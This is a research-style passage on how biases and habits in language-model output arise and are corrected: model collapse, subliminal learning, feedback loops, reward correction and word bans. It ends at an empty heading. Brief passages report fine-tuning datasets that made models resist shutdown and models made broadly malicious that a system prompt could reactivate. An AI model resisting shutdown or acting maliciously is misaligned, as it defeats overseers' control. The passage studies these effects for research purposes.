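The third step uses a search tool. A language model describes ten features of every prompt and ten of every answer in the training data. The tool then finds the 1,000 answer features most similar to the unwanted behaviour and counts the features of the matching prompts. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for, and the search linked this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which had 831 matches. For example, the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of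 those uses are in a single coding dataset. Such counts also need a baseline, because 831 matches in 1,000 would mean little if 80% of all prompts used formal vocabulary.

Counting training examples can suggest the cause of an error, and retraining can test it. About 250 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples correct a false assumption, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question of the same form. Murray and colleagues trained new models, varying the number of these corrections and the number of examples in which the answer accepted a true assumption. Removing corrections or adding examples with true assumptions made the models reject fewer true statements, while they still rejected over 90% of the false ones. This is good evidence that the corrections contributed to the error, at least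 through supervised fine-tuning. The experiment did not include the later reinforcement learning.

Retraining can also miss a cause when either of two datasets is enough to teach a link, because removing only one leaves the link in place. Researchers can catch this by removing the datasets together as well as separately. In the lightning-rod case, the 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to disagree with users, and removing the whole dataset lowered the general rate of denials.

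Biderman and colleagues add that retraining on reshuffled data measures something different from examining the original training run. Data that comes late in training has more influence, so an example could have strongly affected one model and still matter little on average across new runs. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average, while someone explaining an existing model's behaviour needs to know what happened in its own run.

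### Why reading or filtering the data can miss a link

Ye and colleagues tested whether experts could spot a dataset's side effects by reading it. They showed 64 of their datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets increased more than one behaviour and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

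One dataset in the collection contained everyday questions with no connection to distress, and a language model that compared it with real fine-tuning data rated it as equally natural. A model trained on it responded to criticism by apologizing repeatedly. No single example reveals this link, because it depends on what many examples have in common. Because the researchers had looked for datasets with surprising effects, 63% is not an estimate of how well people can judge ordinary data.

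The language model GPT-5.6-sol got 86% right, more than the experts. Much of its advantage came from predicting that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was its usual answer when it missed the intended behaviour and was true of 67% of the datasets. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, it still scored 57%, compared with the experts' 21%.

Filters can also miss these correlations, because they search for words that name the unwanted feature. Searching captions for "ten past ten" would find few of the watch photographs that show that time. Someone who already suspected a pattern in the hands' positions could label the positions in each photograph. Adding those labels to the captions during training is one possible correction.

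Even a perfect text filter can fail to stop subliminal learning. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, they screened the text for the animal and related words, but the teacher still gave animal names a higher probability than an ordinary model would. In one version, students learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Excluding 43 spellings of animal names from those tokens greatly reduced the transfer, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

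## Checking for the effects of training on model-written text

Text from one model can pass a preference to another even when no reader could find the preference in it, but more often the preference is visible in the text. Suppose lighthouses appear in 5% of human stories and 10% of a model's stories, and a second model is trained on an equal mix of the two. Lighthouses then appear in 7.5% of its training stories. If the second model reproduces that rate exactly, it will write about lighthouses 50% more often than people do, without having amplified anything itself. Comparing its stories with its training data would not reveal this excess, because the first model's amplification is already in that data.

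### How chance removes rare items

Training on generated data can also remove content without any preference being involved. Suppose a model learns the exact proportions in 100 samples and then generates 100 new ones, which are the next model's only training data. An item with a 1% share has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% chance of being absent from the new samples. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. (Real language models give unseen text some probability, which makes the loss less final.)

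Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long such items last. For a rare item in a large dataset, the chance that it survives k rounds is about

1 − exp(−λgₖ)

where λ is the number of times it occurs in the original data, g₁ = 1, and each later value is 1 minus e to the power of minus the previous one. The table gives the results.

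| Occurrences in the original data | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

Singletons are therefore the first to disappear, while a common word can last for a very long time. The surviving items become more common, so an item's average share over many runs stays the same. An item that starts with a 20% share eventually reaches 100% in 20% of runs and disappears in the other 80%.

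Variety in a continuous feature, such as the size of a nose, shrinks in a similar way. Suppose each model fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous one and calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. This estimate is 1% too low on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original. Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the average variance over many runs stays constant. But a typical run still ends with about 36% of its original variance, and a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

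### The first prominent demonstration

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They called it model collapse and described two stages. In the early stage, models lose rare content, and in the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment that fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, and then trained each new version on text from the version before. Without any of the original articles in the later rounds, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so a model with a perplexity of 28 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 28 tokens.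 With a random 10% of the original data included in every round, performance fell only slightly.

Later generations of the model produced more of the text that the first model gave a high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. The ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which keeps track of several likely continuations and picks the most probable one overall. Beam search favours likely text even when the model's probabilities are accurate, so some of the narrowing may have come from beam search rather than from chance.

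### What changes when the real data stays

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the early studies had mostly thrown away the old data in each round. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on test stories rose from round to round. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. (The "real" data in this experiment was itself model-written, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced TinyStories.)

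When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large and growing set of generated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the difference.

A simple regression model shows why keeping old data helps. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If equal batches accumulate instead, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the total, so its random error shifts the result by about 1/i as much and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … reaches 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

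Rare content can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of celebrities, accumulating the data in the same way. The later generators still drew both men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

### Which assumption fits practice

Developers don't delete the web after training a model, so accumulation is the more realistic assumption. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence that collapse had been avoided because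 the error had stopped rising.

Researchers still disagree about how to define model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, which makes most sense if any loss of quality counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare content but not to suffer a catastrophic loss of quality. They can't say how much rare content models will lose or how quickly.

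*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, where models collapse arbitrarily quickly.

Earlier studies that added new real data in each round either discarded the old data or assumed that developers could tell real data from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, dropped both assumptions. In their model, each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples to a growing pool, and the next fit treats them all alike. The fitted normal distribution converges to the true one if this sum grows without limit:

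Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool)

When all batches are the same size, the second factor falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If 10% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the errors eventually disappear.

The error can take a very long time to shrink. When less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error in the mean halves each time the number of rounds doubles. When 90% is generated, the number of rounds must grow about 32-fold to halve the error. A developer who trains a handful of models will never see the long-run result.

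A test that only counts the outputs in each category can miss a loss within one of them. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories, adding random changes to some of the generated pictures before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, and pictures of other items that the classifier now labelled as bags had replaced them in the count.

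### When people choose which outputs to keep

Chance removes different items in different runs. Selection pushes every run in the same direction, and it can do so even with unlimited data.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from people's choices without a reward model or any rejected examples.

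If users choose among many candidates according to the Bradley–Terry model, each round multiplies the odds of picture A against picture B by exp(r_A − r_B). After t rounds without any real data, the result is the same as preference training with a penalty of β = 1/t. A reward advantage of 0.1 would raise a style from 1% of outputs to 2.7% after 10 rounds and to 60% after 50. With four candidates and small reward differences, each round has about three quarters of that effect.

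A selection rule can favour a feature without mentioning it. Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled with the most confidence, whatever the class. Over ten rounds the classes became increasingly unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, although the average confidence still rose.

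Selection can also improve a model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses loops in which a verifier filters the generated data. Whether the next model improves depends on how many samples there are, how strict the filter is and how biased the verifier is. The mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data probably also came from selection, since an earlier reward had favoured answers that included them.

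### When amplification stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked how far a skew can grow if people keep adding data. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model to everything collected so far. If each model's output differs from its training data by at most δ, then the output never differs from the original human data by more than

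δ × (m + k)/m

The simplest case shows where this comes from. Let the human rate of a pattern be b, and let every model exceed its training data by exactly δ. The rate s in the data settles when new examples no longer change it, so

s = [m × b + k × (s + δ)] / (m + k)

which gives s = b + δ × k/m. The output is δ higher, at b + δ × (m + k)/m. If the human rate is 10%, each model adds two points and models produce 80% of the new data, the data settles at 18% and the output at 20%. If models produce half of the new data, the figures are 12% and 14%.

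The guarantee is useful only if δ is small, which depends on how the model produces its outputs. For example, suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are labeled "nurse", and nothing in the photographs shows who is a doctor. A program that always picks the likelier label will call every new person a nurse, so doubling the dataset with its labels raises the share of nurses from 67% to 83%. Drawing labels in proportion to their frequency instead keeps the share at 67%.

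The experiments with text show a similar contrast. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on data in which it had written 80% of the new sentences. They counted quotation marks because repetitive outputs often contained many. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 per output. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the formula allows when δ is estimated from the first model.

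### Mixed evidence on social bias

Taori and Hashimoto also used the collection of photographs in which classifiers had exaggerated the gender skew among cooks. For activities that skewed female, women made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first classifier labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new data, and 95% when they labelled half. For activities that skewed male, the share labelled as men also rose. In a different collection, where half the pictures showed dogs, the predicted share of dogs rose by less than one percentage point.

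By contrast, the text became less toxic. About 23% of the original sentences were toxic, compared with 14.5% of those the first GPT-2 model generated. This figure didn't change with top-p sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. A feedback loop can therefore also move a model's output away from the data by making it less toxic than human text.

In a paper for the 2024 computer vision conference CVPR, Chen, Hirota and colleagues gradually replaced the real images in two training collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion. Bias did not rise consistently in the models they trained on these mixtures, and on some tests it fell. Because the pictures all came from one fixed generator, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after many rounds of training on model output. By contrast, in an experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues, GPT-2's political slant grew over ten generations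 of training on its own output.

### How much text models produce, and who repeats it

In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the company's output at about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of what humanity produces. At that rate, a year's output would be 36.5 trillion words, more than twice the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. The figure is almost three years old, and it counts everything the company's models produce, although most chatbot answers stay in private conversations. Estimates of how much model-written text reaches the web depend on detectors, which are still unreliable, so the estimates need the same correction for classifier error as any other measured rate.

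Models also affect what people write and say when they aren't using one. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers and 1,000 conference talks. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks. However, speakers may read from a script that a model helped to write.

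Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for unscripted speech. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they have since extended with data up to April 2026, they analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that of its comparison mix between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin.

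In a test for a direct effect, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people pick up words within minutes, but not how long they keep them.

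In podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common, but after "delve" became known as a sign of AI writing, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the comparison level.

### Why recent human text is a weaker baseline

These changes affect any test that compares a model with human writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol uses "rather than" 15 times as often as research papers from 2019 did, but only twice as often as papers from 2026. If models caused most of the rise in the papers, a comparison with the 2026 papers hides most of the models' effect.

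The error can also go the other way. If people avoid "delve" because it sounds like a chatbot, a model that uses the word as often as people did in 2021 will seem to overuse it.

Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoids both problems, but it becomes outdated. A model writing about events in 2026 will have good reason to use some words more often than any older corpus does. It is safer to report both comparisons and to check them against words that models neither favour nor avoid.

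Yakura and colleagues also conclude that people who have picked up models' habits no longer provide an independent standard, so new human text may not hold later models to the original distribution. In the formula for bounded amplification, b would then move towards the models' output, and the guarantee would no longer hold because it assumes that b stays fixed.

### Running the check

1. Count the pattern in dated documents of the same kind from before and after November 2022. If it was already as common before, model-written text is an unlikely source.
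2. If it became more common afterwards, check whether the documents that contain it also contain other phrases typical of models, such as "a testament to the", more often than similar documents without it.
3. Train small models on equal amounts of data with and without those documents, and compare their outputs.
4. To find out whether the pattern will keep growing, repeat the cycle of generating and retraining with several random seeds. Keep the earlier data and a realistic share of new human data, and generate text with the settings people actually use.
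5. Count rare items separately, because the average loss can stay level while they disappear.

| Result of the repeated runs | Likely process |
|---|---|
| Rare items disappear, but different ones in each run | Chance |
| The same items become more common in every run that selects outputs, but not when the selection is random | Selection |
| The same items become more common even without selection | An error that each model repeats, or the sampling settings |
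| The pattern becomes more common and then levels off | Any of these, held back by the human data |

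## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

The best place to correct a skew is usually the stage that produced it. Developers can change a model's data, rewards and weights, while most users can change only the prompt and sometimes the sampling settings.

| Where the skew arises | What to try first | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Change the proportions, or label the source | Developers |
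| Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tune on examples in the wanted proportions | Developers, and users of open models |
| Preference training | Correct the reward | Developers |
| Sampling | Return to neutral settings | Developers and many users |
| Unknown, because the model is closed | Ask for several answers, or edit the output | Anyone |

Rare facts are a separate case, since they usually need retrieval or a model that declines to answer.

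A correction also needs a target, because without one a developer can't tell whether the correction has gone too far. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared language models' fictional workers with US labour statistics and found that the models often overrepresented women in high-status professions. Some people would call that an error and others an aspiration, and developers can't use the statistics to decide which view to adopt.

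### Changing the data

Rebalancing means adding, removing or reweighting examples until a feature makes up the desired share of the data. Biderman and colleagues warn that setting this share to the target rate doesn't ensure that the output will match it. One reason is that a balanced dataset can still have a skewed matched baseline.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 captioned pictures of mechanics, half of them women. If the captions indicate gender as often as in Stable Diffusion's training data (for 68% of the women and 30% of the men), the captions that don't indicate gender cover 160 women and 350 men. A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles those captions, so the baseline for that prompt is 31% women. To raise the baseline to 50%, women would have to make up about 69% of the pictures. Rewriting the captions to mention gender equally often for women and men would also raise it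 to 50%.

The second reason is that later training and sampling can change the proportions again. If together they square the odds, a 70/30 split in the data becomes 84/16 in the output, and a 70/30 output requires data split about 60/40. Developers rarely know in advance how the proportions will change. In the experiments by Roos and colleagues, the proportion in one trained model's output could be lower or higher than in its data, depending on the sampling settings, so no single proportion in the data would have been right for every setting. A developer can train small models on several proportions and see which gives output closest to the target, but a larger model may respond differently.

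Removing duplicates is a simpler change. If one story appears 50 times in a collection of 1,000, it has 5% of the training weight, and deleting the extra copies reduces that to 0.1%. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that models need substantial repetition to memorise a text word for word. Many apparent cases of memorising a text after one exposure are reconstructions from a common template.

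Deleting copies can't remove a cliché that 50 authors wrote independently, or a pose that thousands of different watch photographs share. It can also make rare facts rarer. If ten copies of one obituary are the only source for a doctor's birthday, deleting nine of them leaves the birthday in the training data only once.

### Labelling the source

Training can also tie a feature to a label, so that the feature becomes less common when the label is absent or different. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text as a label for the first 90% of pretraining. The model learned to predict the text but not the label. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

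Labeling documents with the name of their source site makes a skew easier to control, but doesn't remove it from answers to prompts without a label. Suppose a style appears in 60% of the documents from one site and 5% of those from another, and the two sites supply equal amounts of text. Without labels, the model learns the average rate of 32.5%. With labels, it can learn the two rates separately, and a user who puts the second site's name in the prompt should get the style about 5% of the time. A user who gives no label still gets the average, because the model learns that rate in the last 10% of training.

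Gao and colleagues tested toxicity rather than an overused style. Texts their model wrote after the label "en.wikipedia.org" scored much lower for toxicity than texts it wrote without a label. The label also lowered toxicity in a model trained in the ordinary way, though by less. Even invented addresses worked. One of them, "factquizmaster.com", improved answers to general-knowledge questions.

The labels added almost no overhead and made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with them matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. But a model that had labels throughout training did badly when tested without them. On one set of hard science questions, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training.

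Other studies find narrower benefits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses speed up training, while topic or quality labels make no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) finds that labels help with long prompts but not with short ones, because training with labels makes the model worse at inferring the kind of document from little text. This is a drawback for correcting skews, since many of them show up after short prompts like "Write a story".

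### Naming the unwanted trait

A developer who knows which trait to avoid can name it in an instruction during fine-tuning and leave the instruction out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

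The method seems to work because the instruction already makes Spanish likely. For a simple choice between Spanish and English, each training example raises the log-odds of Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to Spanish. If p is 0.1%, this factor is 0.999. If the instruction raises p to 99%, the factor falls to 0.01, about a hundredth as large. Training then exerts little pressure toward the general change that would also affect prompts without the instruction.

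Two further experiments support this explanation. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the trait gave no protection. An instruction that depended on an invented association, such as a character called Bob who speaks Spanish, worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association.

The method can also separate habits that occur in different examples. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, a model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

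The method adds only one line to each example, but somebody has to suspect the trait first. The line can also weaken a habit the developer wants to keep. The instruction about Spanish impaired GPT-4.1's ability to learn to write in capitals, although this didn't happen in a Qwen model. The method also doesn't erase the trait. Tan and colleagues applied it to models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and the malicious behavior largely disappeared in ordinary use. But a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring it out, so a test under the default prompt alone would miss it.

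### Correcting the reward

If a reward model favours a style, the developer can train it further on pairs of answers that differ only in that style, with the plainer answer marked as better. The reward model can fit these pairs only by lowering its score for the style. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested, including jargon and vagueness. The share of cases in which the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose answers that exaggerated a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models held steady.

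Adding too many pairs can reverse the reward model's preference instead of removing it. Suppose that in 1,000 original pairs the answer with jargon wins 54.4% of the time, and that the reward model learns nothing else about the answers. Adding 88 pairs in which jargon always loses brings its share of wins to 544 out of 1,088, or half, so its reward advantage disappears. Adding 1,000 such pairs reduces its share to 27%, giving it a reward disadvantage of about 1. With a penalty strength of β = 0.05, preference training would then remove jargon almost completely, even from answers that need it. The same method would be a mistake for list formatting, which the human raters mostly liked.

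Mode collapse needs a different change, because preference training can preserve or sharpen an existing imbalance even when the rewards are fair. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. At the optimum of penalised training, a common answer a and a rare answer b are equally likely if

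r_b − r_a = β × ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))

For a 70/30 split and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.085. If both answers earn a reward of 1, MARA raises the rarer one's reward to 1.085, which makes the target 50/50. Bad answers get no bonus. The paper reports more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

MARA depends on recognising good answers reliably. It gives less likely answers a larger bonus, so if the reward model wrongly scores a strange answer as good, training pushes that answer towards being as common as the good ones. Making all good answers equally common may also be the wrong target. If 70% of people would give one answer and 30% another, a simulation of those people should keep the 70/30 split.

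In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, the training program samples a group of answers at each step, sets a target share for each in proportion to its reward, and moves the model towards those shares. On hard optimisation problems, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% with text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. These gains are modest, and solution quality is only indirect evidence of variety.

### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

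Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can be enough when examples of the wanted distribution exist. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four small models on answers to three large surveys. Three of the models had started out with too little variety in their answers, but with enough survey data, two answers from any of the four matched about as often as two people's answers. On programming problems, some models had started out too varied, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level.

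A theorem in the paper explains why. If C is the probability that two independent answers match, p the target distribution and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The divergence on the right is how much the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If people split 70/30 and the model splits 90/10, the gap is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24, the divergence is 0.154, and the square root of the divergence is 0.39. As fine-tuning brings the loss towards its minimum, the bound shrinks to zero, so the gap must shrink too.

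Training on too little data leaves errors. If a model learned the split purely from ten random answers, its matching probability would average 0.622, which is slightly too high. With 1,000 answers, the excess would be negligible. A real model also starts with its own biases, which can make its answers too narrow or too varied until the data outweighs them.

The main difficulty is collecting representative data. Surveys provide it for opinions, but no survey measures how often people want a lighthouse in a story. A later round of preference training could also narrow the range of answers again.

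### Asking for several answers

Users who can't retrain a model can ask it for several answers with a probability for each, a method called verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, recommend asking for five. They argue that the most likely reply to "tell me a joke" is the joke the model produces most often, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a list that resembles what the model learned in pretraining.

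Models asked directly to name a US state mostly gave one of a few answers, such as California or Texas. When asked to list states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures that, averaged over ten lists, were close to the states' frequencies in an open pretraining corpus. In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, with more capable models benefiting more.

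The method can at best restore the proportions learned in pretraining, including any skew in them. It also uses more tokens, because the model writes five answers when the user may need only one, and quality falls if too many are requested at once. It is better to have ordinary software draw from the list than to always take the first answer, which could again be the one the model gives too often.

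Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* prompts the model to make the random draw itself, by writing a random string and then calculating its choice from that string. For a coin toss, the model could write digits, add them up and answer "heads" if the sum is even.

The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose each digit is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the sum of n digits is even is

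(1 + (−0.4)ⁿ)/2

which is 30% for one digit, 49.5% for five and 50.005% for ten. Sakana AI, a research company, reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to the accuracy of real random sampling. On a test of varied writing, the method beat the alternatives in all six categories. It would fail if the model wrote the same string every time or made mistakes in the arithmetic.

A company can also change prompts without telling the user. Biderman and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this after its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". The company added words like "Black" or "female" to the prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's own tendency stayed the same, so any prompt the system failed to edit would still have produced the old skew.

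### What takes the place of a banned word

Telling a model not to use a word is the easiest correction, and the one most likely to look more successful than it is. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested eight ways of reducing repeated character names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. They also separated matches on names that were already common before the correction from matches on newly common names.

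| | Before the ban | After banning each model's top 20 names |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on names that were already common | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Matches on other names | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| All matches | 7.3% | 1.6% |

Counting only the old favourite names would show a reduction of 97%, but the real reduction was 78% because new favourites partly replaced them. Gemma, for example, started using "Hemlock". The researchers conclude that bans merely displace the concentration. That is too strong for the average model, since most of the repetition disappeared, but it fits some individual models. Llama 3.3 rarely named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. It then used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times, and its rate of matches rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

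The ban also made the names stranger. The share found in official registers of first names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition, which rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models.

Asking the model for alternatives worked better. The model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program picked one set. This reduced matches by 89%. Keeping a running count of names and rejecting any already in frequent use raised the reduction to 95%, and the share of real names stayed much closer to the original. This approach took 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly. The strictest version also reused names less often than human authors do.

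Software can enforce a ban during sampling, but a program that blocks single tokens may have to block "cat" to stop "catatonic", because the longer word starts with that token. *Antislop* describes a sampler that waits until the whole banned phrase appears, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and tries again. At full strength, it removed every phrase on lists of up to 8,000 without lowering the quality scores, but frequent backtracking slowed generation by 69% to 96%.

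The same researchers therefore trained the change into the model. At the point where a banned phrase would begin, their method raises the probability of several suitable alternatives and keeps the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary close to their old values. It removed 83% to 92% of the phrases, and writing quality stayed within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization on the same examples removed about 80% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Displacement still occurred with the first method. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave a model trained with it a list of banned names, "Fitzwilliam" became the name the model used most.

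Something similar may happen between versions of commercial models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing company Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. *Antislop* found that a related pattern, "It's not X, it's Y", was 6.3 times as common in some older models as in human writing. Neither study shows that suppressing dashes made corrective phrases more common.

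### Corrections that overshoot

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured how often several companies' models used em dashes, with and without instructions to suppress formatting. With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 per 1,000 words to 0.19. The human samples averaged 3.23 and the lowest was 0.33, so the model went from using too many em dashes to using fewer than any human sample. Some other models stayed well above the human average despite the instructions, so one instruction can't suit every model.

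Social corrections can overshoot too. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in various occupations and made 65% to over 80% of the characters women. As the title suggests, raising the average share of women doesn't remove the stereotypes. Suppose a model shows women as 10% of mechanics, 50% of reporters and 90% of nurses, and a correction multiplies the odds of a woman by four in every occupation. The shares rise to 31%, 80% and 97%. Women are now a majority overall, but mechanics are still the most likely to be men and nurses the most likely to be women.

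*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tests several corrections for one habit in models' writing, the use of epanorthosis. This is the rhetorical figure of correcting what one has just said, as in "This is not a job. It is a calling." The table gives its frequency per 10,000 words in Italian texts, where human writers use it about 12 times in arguments and 14 times in speeches. The tests used different models and prompts, so each row is best read on its own.

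| Correction | Texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line telling the model to avoid the figure | Arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Writing six versions and keeping the one with the fewest | Arguments | 75.0 | 29.1 |
| Asking the model to rewrite its draft | Arguments | 75.0 | 0 |
| Direct preference optimization on 570 pairs | Mixed | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers | Mixed | 75.4 | 1.7 |

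Direct preference optimization made the habit worse, even though the model had learned to rank the training pairs correctly. Checking a correction therefore requires counting the habit in new text, even when results on the training pairs are good.

With the one-line instruction, none of the three Claude models matched the human rate, although their average came close. The two larger models stopped using the figure entirely, while the smallest used it about half as often as before.

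Supervised fine-tuning also overcorrected, so Boggia applied only part of the weight change. At three quarters of full strength, arguments scored 12.3, almost exactly the human rate, but speeches had already dropped to zero at half strength. Advertising texts first got worse, rising from 68.5 to 96.0 at a quarter of full strength, and then improved. These figures come from twelve texts per genre and setting. If the twelve arguments totaled 5,000 words, a score of 12 would mean six cases, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

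The counting program may also be less accurate on human text than on model text. In a hand-checked Italian sample, 82% of the cases an early version found in model-written text were real, compared with 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" usually have other uses. If those percentages apply here, a score of 12 means about ten real cases for a model and two for a person, so a model with the same score as people could still be using the figure about five times as often.

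### Checking the result

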